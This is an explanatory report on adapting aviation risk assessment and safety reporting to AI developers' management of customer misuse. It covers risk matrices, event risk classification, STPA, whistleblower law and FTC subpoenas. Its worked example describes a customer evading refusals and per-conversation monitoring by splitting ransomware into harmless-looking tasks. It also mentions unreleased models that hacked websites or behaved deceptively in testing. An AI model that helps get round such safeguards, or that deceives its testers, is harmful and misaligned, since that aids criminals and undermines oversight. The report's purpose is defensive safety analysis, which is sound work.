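| Outcome | Attacks that investigators trace to the model | Victims may not know which model the attacker used, if any |
| Precursor | Accounts banned for trying to write ransomware | The count depends on how hard the developer looks |
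| Precursor | Share of randomly chosen conversations that contain an attempt | Rare misuse requires a very large sample |
| Control | Share of test requests that the model refuses | Tests may differ from real attempts |
| Control | Share of test accounts, run by staff, that monitoring detects | Staff may behave differently from criminals |

The number of banned accounts is the easiest indicator to collect but the hardest to interpret. Leaving aside users banned by mistake, it equals the number of accounts misusing the model multiplied by the share that the developer detects. Suppose 10,000 accounts try to write ransomware, and the developer detects 2% of them and bans those 200. The next quarter, it hires more investigators and detects 4%, while misuse falls to 7,500 accounts. Bans rise to 300 even though there is less misuse. If misuse then grows to 20,000 accounts and the developer detects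 only 1%, bans fall back to 200, which looks like an improvement. Because the developer sees only the bans, it cannot tell whether misuse or detection has changed.

Dividing the number of detected misuse attempts by the total number of users corrects for growth in the business but not for changes in detection. Random sampling is better because the developer knows how many conversations it has checked, but it can miss rare misuse. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find no attempts, the true share could still be 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 conversations in a month with 100 million.

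Indicators of control performance suffer less from the detection problem because the developer chooses the number of trials. If its staff send the model 1,000 different ransomware requests and the model complies with 20, the safeguard has failed in 2% of the tests. More misuse by customers or more investigators would not change that figure. Test accounts can also help the developer estimate the number of offending accounts from the number of bans. If monitoring catches 40 of 100 test accounts and finds real offenders equally often, 200 bans imply about 500 offending accounts.

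These figures depend on the quality of the tests. Three hundred refusals out of 300 put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1% if the requests are independent and resemble what customers send. Three hundred rewordings of one request would justify much less confidence, and real attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Even a true failure rate of 1% would let 1,000 requests through if customers made 100,000 attempts. If investigators find one customer who has obtained working ransomware, the developer should reassess the safeguard without waiting for a second or third point above the line.

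## Can a risk matrix rank deliberate misuse?

When a developer learns that a customer has obtained working ransomware from its model, it has to estimate the size of the risk. Aviation organisations usually make such estimates with a risk matrix, a grid that combines a rating for probability with a rating for severity. The cell where the two ratings meet determines whether the organisation must act and who may accept the risk. Matrices have mathematical faults that affect every kind of risk, and deliberate misuse adds a further difficulty because its probability depends on what other people decide to do.

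### ICAO's five-by-five matrix

ICAO's *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023) reproduces the example matrix from the *Safety Management Manual*, which has five levels on each scale and three tolerability regions.

| Probability | A: Catastrophic | B: Hazardous | C: Major | D: Minor | E: Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
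| 4: Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2: Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1: Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A "frequent" outcome is likely to occur many times, and an "occasional" one is likely to occur sometimes. A "remote" outcome is unlikely but has occurred rarely, an "improbable" one is not known to have occurred, and an "extremely improbable" one is almost inconceivable. A "catastrophic" outcome means multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft. A "hazardous" one means serious injury, major damage to equipment, or a crew too strained to be relied on to do their work properly. A "major" outcome is a serious incident or an injury, a "minor" one is a nuisance or a minor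 incident, and a "negligible" one has few consequences.

If severity is scored from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic and added to the probability number, totals of 8 or more are intolerable, totals of 5 to 7 are tolerable, and totals of 4 or less are acceptable. The one exception is a hazardous outcome that is extremely improbable, which ICAO accepts although it totals 5. The overrun into the sea in the earlier example would move from 2A to 3A, and so from tolerable to intolerable.

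An organisation with an intolerable risk must reduce it immediately or stop the activity. It may continue with a tolerable risk, but a manager may have to accept that risk. An acceptable risk needs no further controls. Companies can also attach their own conditions to a cell in the matrix. In ICAO's examples, a company allows a 3C risk for only one month or 50 flight hours, with extra precautions, and a 3D risk only after its safety review board has formally accepted it. The highest level of management has to set the boundaries between the three categories, because they determine how much risk the company is prepared to take.

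When a cell of the matrix determines how much work follows, people have a reason to choose a convenient one. ICAO describes users who "cook" the definitions or the data to reach the green region, or who rate only a harmless consequence. Some companies lower the likelihood before a new control is fully in place, for example before the last employee has completed the training, or leave a rating unchanged after an event that contradicts it. Inspections in Europe found cases of incorrect use that neither the company's own safety assurance nor the regulator had challenged.

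### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating even when its user is honest, according to the mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008).

The simplest case is a matrix of four cells, with probability and severity each running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. The size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. One risk has a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.45, so it falls in the low-low cell, and its size is 0.18. Another has a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1. Its probability puts it in a higher-rated cell, but its size is 0.09. A manager who follows the matrix will deal with the second risk first, although the first is twice as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this "risk inversion" and repeats an example of Cox's in which it affects two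 environmental hazards.

The errors become systematic when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning severe outcomes are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose the probability and severity of each of a company's hazards add up to 0.75.

| Probability | Severity | Size of the risk | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Higher-rated |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low-low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low-low |
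| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Higher-rated |

Every hazard in the low-low cell has a risk above 0.125, and every hazard in a higher-rated cell has a risk below that. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such conditions.

Aviation deliberately creates this correlation between severity and rarity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, calls for major failures to be remote, hazardous ones extremely remote and catastrophic ones extremely improbable. The possible failures in a certified aircraft therefore tend to be mild or very rare. Misuse of AI models probably has a similar pattern, since far more people want to write spam than to build a biological weapon.

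Cox found two further problems that adding cells does not necessarily solve. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different size. For example, ICAO's top severity level begins at multiple deaths, so an attack on a hospital that killed three patients would fall in the same severity column as a pandemic that killed three million people.

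### Failures and choices

ICAO suggests several questions for estimating probability, including whether similar occurrences have happened before, whether other equipment of the same type might have the same defect, how many people follow the procedure, and for what share of the time the equipment is in use. These questions work for a worn seal or a misread checklist because similar conditions tend to produce similar failures at a similar rate, and no one is directing those failures at the aircraft that mechanics have neglected.

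Attackers look for neglected defences, so past frequency is a poor guide to how likely an attack is. A method of getting a model to write ransomware may have no recorded use until somebody posts it on a forum, and then thousands of people may try it within a week. Its rating on ICAO's probability scale would rise from "improbable" to "frequent", although the model and its safeguards had not changed.

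Attackers can also try again. If a model refuses 99% of ransomware requests and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should have a higher chance.

Aircraft designers often install a second system in case the first one fails, but this method gives less protection against deliberate misuse. If two aircraft systems each fail once in 10,000 flights and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 100 million. An AI developer can't multiply the failure rates of refusal and monitoring in the same way, because a customer who gets past the refusals and is then caught by monitoring can open a new account, reuse the requests that worked and concentrate on avoiding detection.

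The FAA does not apply its design probabilities to deliberate attacks. In its guidance, the "external events" that manufacturers must consider include gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage or similar intentional acts.

### Aviation's division between safety and security

The international rules make the same division. In Annex 19, ICAO defines an accident partly by deaths and serious injuries, but excludes injuries "inflicted by other persons", so one passenger stabbing another does not count as an accident. The exclusion covers only injuries, so a bomb that damaged the aircraft's structure could still meet the definition. But preventing such attacks falls under Annex 17, on security, which covers hijacking, sabotage and other unlawful interference.

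A security measure can affect safety, however. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, airlines reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In its guide to the matrix, ICAO uses the case to warn that a control can create new risks.

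Amendment 2 adds advice on this problem in a new note to the requirement on risk assessment. ICAO says it is beneficial to consider how measures in other domains, such as security, affect safety, "and vice versa". Notes are not part of the Standards, so a company can ignore the advice without breaking an international rule.

Misuse of AI models belongs on the security side of this division. A developer that copied only Annex 19 would adopt rules written mainly for failures and honest mistakes, and still need a way to assess attackers. It would also face a version of the cockpit-door problem, because a filter that blocks every question about ransomware may stop some criminals but may also keep a hospital's technicians from getting help to remove it.

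### One misuse case, several methods

Suppose a customer divides a ransomware program into a dozen coding tasks. The model completes them all because none is objectionable by itself, and monitoring does not flag the account. A security company finds the finished program on a rented server before anyone has used it and alerts the model's developer.

The developer's risk register includes the risk that criminals will use the model to attack a hospital. The risk was rated 2A, catastrophic but improbable, because no such attack was known, and there has still been none. Safety risk concerns the consequence, which here is the attack, so an assessor who reads ICAO's probability scale literally could leave the rating at 2A. Another assessor might reason that an attack has become more likely and choose 3A, which is intolerable. The decision depends on judging how likely an attack now is, and the matrix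 provides no method for doing that.

#### Event risk classification

A group of aviation safety professionals developed a method that largely avoids this step. As ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes it, the analyst takes an event that has already happened, identifies the most credible accident it could have become, and judges how effective the remaining barriers against that accident were. These two judgments give a score from 1 to 2,500. For a catastrophic accident, the score is 50 if the remaining barriers were effective, 500 if they were minimal and 2,500 if they were not effective.

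In the ransomware case, refusal and monitoring had both failed, leaving only the hospital's own defences and a lucky discovery by outsiders to prevent an attack with the program. An analyst could reasonably rate that remaining protection as minimal and score the event at 500, although nobody was harmed. This is a large improvement on the matrix for misuse findings, because the score depends on how close the event came to disaster, not on how often such disasters have happened.

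The European Risk Classification Scheme, which authorities in the European Union have had to apply to occurrence reports since 2023, uses the same idea. It also grades the potential accident by how many people could have died. A developer that did the same could distinguish an attack on one hospital from a pandemic.

ICAO states several limits of event risk classification. It applies only to past events, so an organisation needs another method for risks that have not yet caused an event. It requires a model of the barriers in the field, and its designers intended it only for aviation. Nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and the group that created it no longer meets. An AI developer would need its own list of barriers and would have to decide, for example, whether a victim's backups count as one. Airlines can also add up the scores of many events to see whether risk is rising, but a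 developer's total, like its count of banned accounts, would rise whenever it hired more investigators.

#### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts often divide probability into two parts. Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds. They multiply threat by vulnerability and by the consequence of a successful attack. In the ransomware case, the developer's staff could repeat the customer's trick 100 times. If it worked 80 times, they would replace their earlier estimate of vulnerability to this kind of attack with 80%, and could leave the threat estimate unchanged. Separating the two is sensible because a developer can test its own safeguards even though it cannot survey criminals to estimate the threat.

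Cox criticised the multiplication in another 2008 article, on terrorism, partly because it ignores correlations between the factors. Suppose that half the time a safeguard has a weakness that attackers know about, so threat and vulnerability are both 0.9. The rest of the time, both are 0.1. Each averages 0.5, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets a 25% probability of a successful attack. The true figure is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 41%. The formula underestimates the probability because attackers try more often when the defence is weak.

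He also objected that such scores are a poor guide to spending on defence. If one trick works on 50% of attempts and another on 40%, attackers who switch to the second after the first is completely blocked will still succeed 40% of the time. A developer would have to estimate how many attackers would switch, which the formula does not include.

#### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't require analysts to estimate probabilities. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends that AI developers consider it, and describes its four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map the people, teams and programs that control the system, with the instructions each gives and the feedback each receives. Next they look for ways each control action could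 be unsafe. Finally they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

STPA defines a hazard as a condition of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. An analyst studying misuse can therefore assume that a capable attacker will appear, without having to estimate how often. For the ransomware case, the third and fourth stages might produce the following.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
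|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Monitoring does not flag the account | The software checks each conversation separately |
| It does harm itself | Staff ban a hospital technician who is studying ransomware | Reviewers see the code but not its purpose |
| It comes too late | Staff ban the customer after the program is finished | Flagged accounts wait several days for review |
| It ends too soon | Staff stop watching for the customer after the ban | Nobody expects the customer to open a new account |

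The first row shows the developer that it needs a new control, monitoring that examines all of an account's tasks together. A matrix cell or a score of 500 would show only that the problem was serious.

The case also shows why a search for broken parts can miss a danger, since the model handled each individual task correctly. ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) describes a similar case in aviation, in which an engine protection system twice shut down both engines of an aircraft as it slowed on the runway after landing. Each engine had performed as its designers specified, and investigators found that no part had failed and that the pilots had broken no rule or procedure.

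Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems other methods miss. ICAO also describes the design of an aircraft's smoke control system, in which analysts identified 43 safety constraints, 16 of them only through a systems approach. Mylius reports a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Neither study concerned attackers, and Mylius's demonstration concerns a model that might leak its developer's code, so the case for using STPA against human misuse still rests mainly on argument.

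STPA's main disadvantage is that it does not rank its findings. A full analysis can produce a long list of unsafe actions, and a developer with limited staff still has to decide which to correct first. ICAO also warns that the training may burden small organisations. Its experts rate the matrix as suitable for simple systems but not for complex ones. They recommend STPA for complex systems and have some reservations about using it for simple ones. They rate ARMS well for simple and complicated systems and less well for complex ones. These ratings are expert judgments, not the results of a trial comparing the methods.

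### The case for keeping the matrix

Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices in an essay to which ICAO refers its readers. He argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities more consistent and directs managers to the highest risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He agrees that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In reply to Cox, he notes that a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose does not reflect how people use the drug. In his view, studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the inputs people give it has the same limitation.

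Low cost is another advantage of the risk matrix. A small organisation needs only a paper template and some instructions, and everyone from a mechanic to a chief executive can read the result.

The lack of precision also matters less than it seems from the numerical examples. The four-cell matrix did not correctly distinguish a risk of 0.18 from one of 0.09, but nobody can estimate the risk of misuse to within a factor of two. In one of ICAO's examples, an airline wants to return aircraft to service after long storage without proper maintenance. ICAO describes the probability of malfunctions as "very high" but rates it "occasional" rather than "frequent". Either rating makes the risk intolerable, so the aircraft stay on the ground. A rough sorting is enough for the many decisions like this one.

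A company can also design a matrix with smaller ranking errors. Suppose each level on both scales covers a tenfold range and the rating is the sum of the two levels, which is nearly how ICAO's regions work. A risk rated one point higher than another can still be the smaller risk, but by less than a factor of ten. A risk rated two points higher can never be smaller. One of the sample probability scales in ICAO's guide has steps of about this size, with typical frequencies of one in 140 flights, one in 1,100, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The severity scale would also need a numerical measure, such as the number of people harmed.

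None of this helps to estimate how likely an attacker is to choose a particular action, because precise bands are of little use to someone who does not know which band applies. Cox also observed that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. The defence is therefore convincing when a matrix is used to sort familiar failures, but much weaker when it is used to decide that a misuse finding can wait.

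A developer could still use the matrix's ratings to determine which manager has the authority to decide on a risk, but base those ratings on severity alone. If the most credible outcome of a misuse finding were catastrophic, the accountable executive would have to decide what to do about it. The executive would receive more findings than under a full matrix, including some that turned out to be trivial, but nobody could keep a serious one from the executive by rating it "improbable". AI developers' capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to what a model can do, already avoid some of the need to estimate probability in a similar way.

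## Why do people report, and what protects them?

A serious problem reaches the accountable executive only if somebody reports it. At the coastal airport, flight data alone could not have shown why crews were descending so late. Without the first officer's report, the airline might have found the pattern months later and wrongly blamed the crews. Other problems, such as the uncalibrated tool at Flyslow, leave no data at all. A fall in reporting also distorts the indicators, because it can look like an improvement in safety.

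People report readily when reporting carries little risk for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine American industries, cites an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots who hit a bird have usually done nothing wrong, so they have little reason to hide it. But a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may have broken a regulation, and reporting it could give evidence to the agency that can suspend the pilot's licence.

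In aviation, a policy called just culture protects people from punishment for honest mistakes that they report, but not for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The policy needs this exception because few passengers would accept an amnesty for a drunk pilot. It is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide afterwards whether a mistake was honest, and employees have to trust that person before they report.

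Denmark's experience suggests that protecting people who report can greatly increase reporting. In 2001 a new Danish law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and shielded those who reported from punishment. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in its first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

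### Reporting to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA started a national reporting programme the next year and soon handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, the US space agency, which also does aviation research and has no power over anyone's licence.

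In the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and telephone number on a separate strip. Reports are confidential but not anonymous, so NASA's analysts can call the reporter if an account is unclear. The analysts then return the strip, stamped with the date, and remove identifying details from the account before adding it to a public database.

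FAA rules prohibit the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The reporter also gets limited immunity. Even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it will not fine the reporter or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
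- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The stamped strip is proof that the person filed a report. The immunity covers only the penalty, so the FAA can still record that a violation occurred.

This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, and it seems to work. According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports and has provided safety information that was unavailable elsewhere. They attribute its success partly to the choice of NASA to run it and partly to the FAA's effort to involve the industry early in the design. But the incentive also affects what people report. A pilot has more reason to write to NASA about an altitude violation that the FAA might punish than about a badly worded checklist, so the number of reports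 about a problem is a poor measure of how often it occurs.

NASA's independence also has a drawback for the assurance loop. Because NASA conceals who sent a report, an airline may never learn that one of its own crews reported a problem caused by its procedures. NASA can send an alert about an urgent hazard, but it cannot make an airline reassess a risk.

### Reporting to the employer

Airlines close this gap with programmes of their own. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and how to respond, such as by giving the employee extra training or changing a procedure. If it accepts the report, the airline agrees not to discipline the employee and the FAA forgoes penalties. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve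 crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional disregard for safety. The airline learns about its own problems directly, and employees usually have a union representative who helps decide whether an act was a mistake or misconduct.

Part 5 requires less. Section 5.71(a)(7), as republished on the website CustomsMobile, requires a confidential system that lets employees report "without concern of reprisal for reporting". It does not require a union representative, an outside recipient or immunity from the FAA. Because the rule protects only the act of reporting, an employer could argue that it is punishing the mistake and not the report. A company has to settle this issue in the disciplinary terms of its safety policy.

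### What Annex 19 protects

In Annex 19, ICAO asks governments to protect reports through national law, following the principles in Appendix 3. Under these principles, states must ensure that nobody discloses safety data to the public, uses them in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or organisations, or uses them for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety. A government may still act on a report to fix a hazard, for example by having a confusing runway sign replaced after a pilot reports it.

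A "competent authority", which may be a court, can make an exception in three cases:

- Facts reasonably indicate that the event may have been caused by gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity, as national law defines them.
- Release is necessary for the proper administration of justice, and its benefits outweigh the likely harm to future reporting.
- Release is necessary for safety, and its benefits outweigh the same harm.

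The first exception is the widest, because the authority does not have to weigh the effect on future reporting and "may have been caused" is easy to satisfy. Its scope also depends on what a country treats as a crime. If the criminal code covers ordinary carelessness that endangers an aircraft, almost any honest mistake could count as possible criminal activity, and Appendix 3 would then give a pilot little protection.

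Even after granting an exception, a state must use safeguards if the data go into legal proceedings. ICAO's examples include closed hearings, protective orders that limit who may see a document, private review by a judge, and the removal of names. States with freedom-of-information laws must exempt voluntarily supplied safety data from them. If an authority releases data to the public, it must respect privacy law or publish only a summary or a version without names. Each state's system for collecting safety data also needs a custodian, a person or organisation that applies these protections and handles requests for reports, refusing them where necessary. Cockpit voice recordings and similar workplace recordings get the same protection, partly because few other professions have to accept audio recording throughout the working day.

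These protections are a Standard only for voluntary reports. For reports that the law requires, which tend to concern more serious events, ICAO merely recommends that states extend the protection. A legal duty to report reduces the need for an incentive, but people who expect punishment can still leave out the most useful detail, or not report at all and hope that nobody noticed the event. ICAO also only recommends that aviation authorities agree in advance with prosecutors and courts on how to handle such data. Advance agreement matters because a prosecutor who first learns of Appendix 3 after a fatal crash is unlikely to be receptive to it.

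### European and American law

The European Union goes further in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report specified occurrences within 72 hours, and the regulation protects both these reports and voluntary ones. An employer may not penalise a person for what a report reveals unless the person acted wilfully or showed both "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each organisation must adopt internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks them.

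The United States has no single equivalent. Its main statute, section 44735 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, prevents the FAA from releasing safety reports under the Freedom of Information Act. It covers the voluntary programmes and, since May 2024, anything a company submits for the purpose of an SMS, even when a regulation requires the submission. This includes summaries of staff reports that aircraft makers send to the FAA. Section 44735 applies automatically, whereas an older section, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, restricts disclosure only after the FAA has made certain findings about its effects.

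| | Appendix 3 | EU Regulation 376/2014 | 49 U.S.C. 44735 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | Recommended only | Protected | Protected if submitted for an SMS |
| Discipline by the employer | Barred, with exceptions | Barred, with exceptions | Not covered |
| Penalties from authorities | Barred, with exceptions | Restricted, but criminal law still applies | Not covered |
| Release to the public | Barred, with exceptions | Barred, with exceptions | Barred unless identities are removed |
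| Lawsuits against the company | Barred, with exceptions | No use to attribute blame or liability | Not covered |

The American exception for de-identified data applies only if the FAA has removed information that would identify companies as well as individuals. A journalist can therefore learn that airlines have a problem with a certain kind of landing approach, but not which airlines have it.

### When courts obtain the reports

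Section 44735 binds the FAA and other federal agencies that receive the data from it. It does not stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy, and neither did the older law in force when a Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006. The crew took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Plaintiffs in the resulting lawsuits asked for reports that Comair's employees had made under the Aviation Safety Action Program. Comair objected that disclosure would discourage reporting, but in 2008 a federal court ordered it to produce them because Congress had restricted disclosure by the FAA, not by airlines. In 1997, another federal court had recognised a limited privilege for American Airlines' reports after a crash near Cali, Colombia. A pilot who files a report therefore cannot be sure how a court will treat it.

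Prosecutors have obtained safety data too. After an Ansett New Zealand aircraft crashed near Palmerston North in June 1995, killing four people, the police obtained the cockpit voice recording through the courts. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and the case lasted until 2001, when a jury returned an acquittal. By then, other pilots would have noticed that the police could obtain a recording made for safety purposes.

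But the families in Lexington had a good argument. If employees had warned Comair about a danger and the company had ignored them, the reports might have been the best proof of that. Secrecy can protect a negligent company as well as an honest mechanic. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. During US investigations of car defects, some manufacturers gave regulators misleading answers or denied that a defect concerned safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied.

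The case for secrecy is strongest for the reporter's name, because that person would not have reported without it, and weaker for the company's response. The 2024 extension of section 44735 cannot be justified as an incentive for companies to submit SMS data when the law already requires them to, although it may make their submissions franker. A reasonable compromise would keep reporters' identities and words confidential but let courts see what the company knew and how it responded.

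### An employee is not a misuser

An employee who reports a weak safeguard is an AI developer's closest equivalent to a pilot. Suppose an engineer set up the monitoring software to check each conversation separately, and later realises that this is how the ransomware customer escaped notice. The engineer made an honest mistake that the company could take months to discover, and may fear losing a job or a promotion by reporting it. If the company punishes the engineer, others will report less.

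Aviation's protections for people who report give AI developers no reason to be lenient towards misusers. The customer who split the ransomware into a dozen harmless-looking tasks did not report anything. A security company caught them, as a developer might in other cases, and just culture would punish such deliberate wrongdoing even in a pilot. Closing the account or informing the police does not discourage reports, because criminals would not have sent any.

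Some outsiders deserve protection. A researcher who finds that splitting up a task defeats the safeguard, and tells the developer, has broken the terms of use just as a criminal using the same method would, but should not lose an account for it. Ordinary users may also notice problems, but they tend to tell the company they deal with directly. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem product had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A developer whose model reaches people through other companies' products therefore needs those companies to pass complaints on.

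Investigators who look for misuse face pressure because their findings can delay a launch or require an expensive new control, not because they have made a mistake. They need a way to reach the accountable executive without going through the manager whose product they are criticising.

### What the law gives AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest American law to a reporting protection for AI staff. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating when employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents report a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" or a violation of SB 53. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel, tell the reporter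 each month what they have done about the report, and inform their directors and officers at least quarterly. The monthly update, which Part 5 lacks, is useful because people stop reporting when nothing seems to happen.

SB 53's protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident, with one of several listed causes, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The ransomware customer directed every step, so SB 53 may well not protect the engineer who reports the monitoring gap. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any industry, but it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a poorly configured monitoring system is not necessarily illegal.

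The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Like the California statute, it protects people who report that the company broke a rule. Aviation reporting was built for people who say "I made a mistake" or "this procedure doesn't work", and the California and EU laws give these people little protection.

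### The FTC's demands

Even a developer that treats its staff well has a reason to avoid written findings, because a regulator may demand them. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A person familiar with the subpoenas told Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that they run to more than 50 pages for each company and ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The subpoenas followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing, not misuse by customers, but such a request could just as easily cover a record of how a safeguard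 failed against a customer.

OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

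The FTC must generally keep documents it subpoenas confidential, but it can use them in litigation. AI developers have no equivalent of Appendix 3, under which an authority weighs the value of the evidence against the effect on future reporting. Suppose a developer's risk register records that a known trick defeats a safeguard in 80% of tests, and that the company took four months to strengthen the safeguard. In an airline's hazard log, an entry like that shows the loop working, if slowly, but a lawyer suing the developer could present it as proof that the company knew its product was unsafe.

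Wei and Heim warn that firms that fear litigation may intentionally keep less documentation, which would leave the loop without the records it needs. Yet complete secrecy would be worse. If a developer advertises its safeguards as reliable while its own tests show that they fail, it has misled consumers, and a consumer protection agency ought to see the test records.

### Choices for a reporting system

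Wei and Heim recommend considering separate systems for learning and for accountability, since few systems in the nine industries they studied do both well. A voluntary channel for learning works badly if its reports lead to fines, but a compulsory channel needs penalties for companies that don't report. A non-regulatory agency could run the voluntary channel, as NASA does for aviation.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) probably would not transfer easily to AI. American railways copied it, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and their employees have almost no unions to sit on a committee like the ones at airlines. A system inside each company, with reports going to someone outside the product teams, looks like a more realistic start than a national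 one. Exchanges between companies could come later.

Every reporting channel should accept near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The proportions may differ for AI, but a developer that records only proven attacks would leave out the ransomware that a security company found before anyone used it.

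The threshold for reporting also needs precise wording, because companies exploit vague thresholds. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. If an AI developer asks staff to report "serious misuse", they could similarly argue that a case isn't serious enough to report. A requirement to report "any case in which the model completed a prohibited task" would be harder to evade, although a developer with millions of users would need software to sort the cases.

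## What does pooling data between companies add?

An airline whose employees report every mistake still learns only about its own flights. Suppose twenty airlines fly the same type of aircraft, and at each of them the autopilot disconnects without warning about once every five years. A software update then makes the fault five times as common, and in the following year each airline has one case. None of them has much reason to worry, because even at the old rate an airline has an 18% chance of at least one case in any year. Together, though, the airlines have twenty cases, compared with an average of four a year at the old rate. At that rate, a year with twenty or more cases would happen about once in 100 million years.

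Pooling also shortens the time it takes to show that accidents are rare. A single airline would need 30 accident-free years to show an accident rate below one per million flights, while twenty airlines of the same size, pooling their data, would need 18 accident-free months.

Comparing data between airlines can also help find the cause of a problem. The airline in the worked example could have compared its unstable approaches at the coastal airport with those of other airlines that land there. A rise at every airline would have suggested that the cause was the controllers or the runway, while a rise at only this airline would have suggested that it was the airline's own procedures.

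Pooling data works only if the airlines count the same thing. If one airline judges whether an approach is stable at 1,000 feet and another at 500, their combined rate of unstable approaches means little. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a report on a meeting of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels, lists fragmented data and inconsistent terminology among the industry's obstacles. It also describes how some organisations struggle to turn their data into timely action.

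### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

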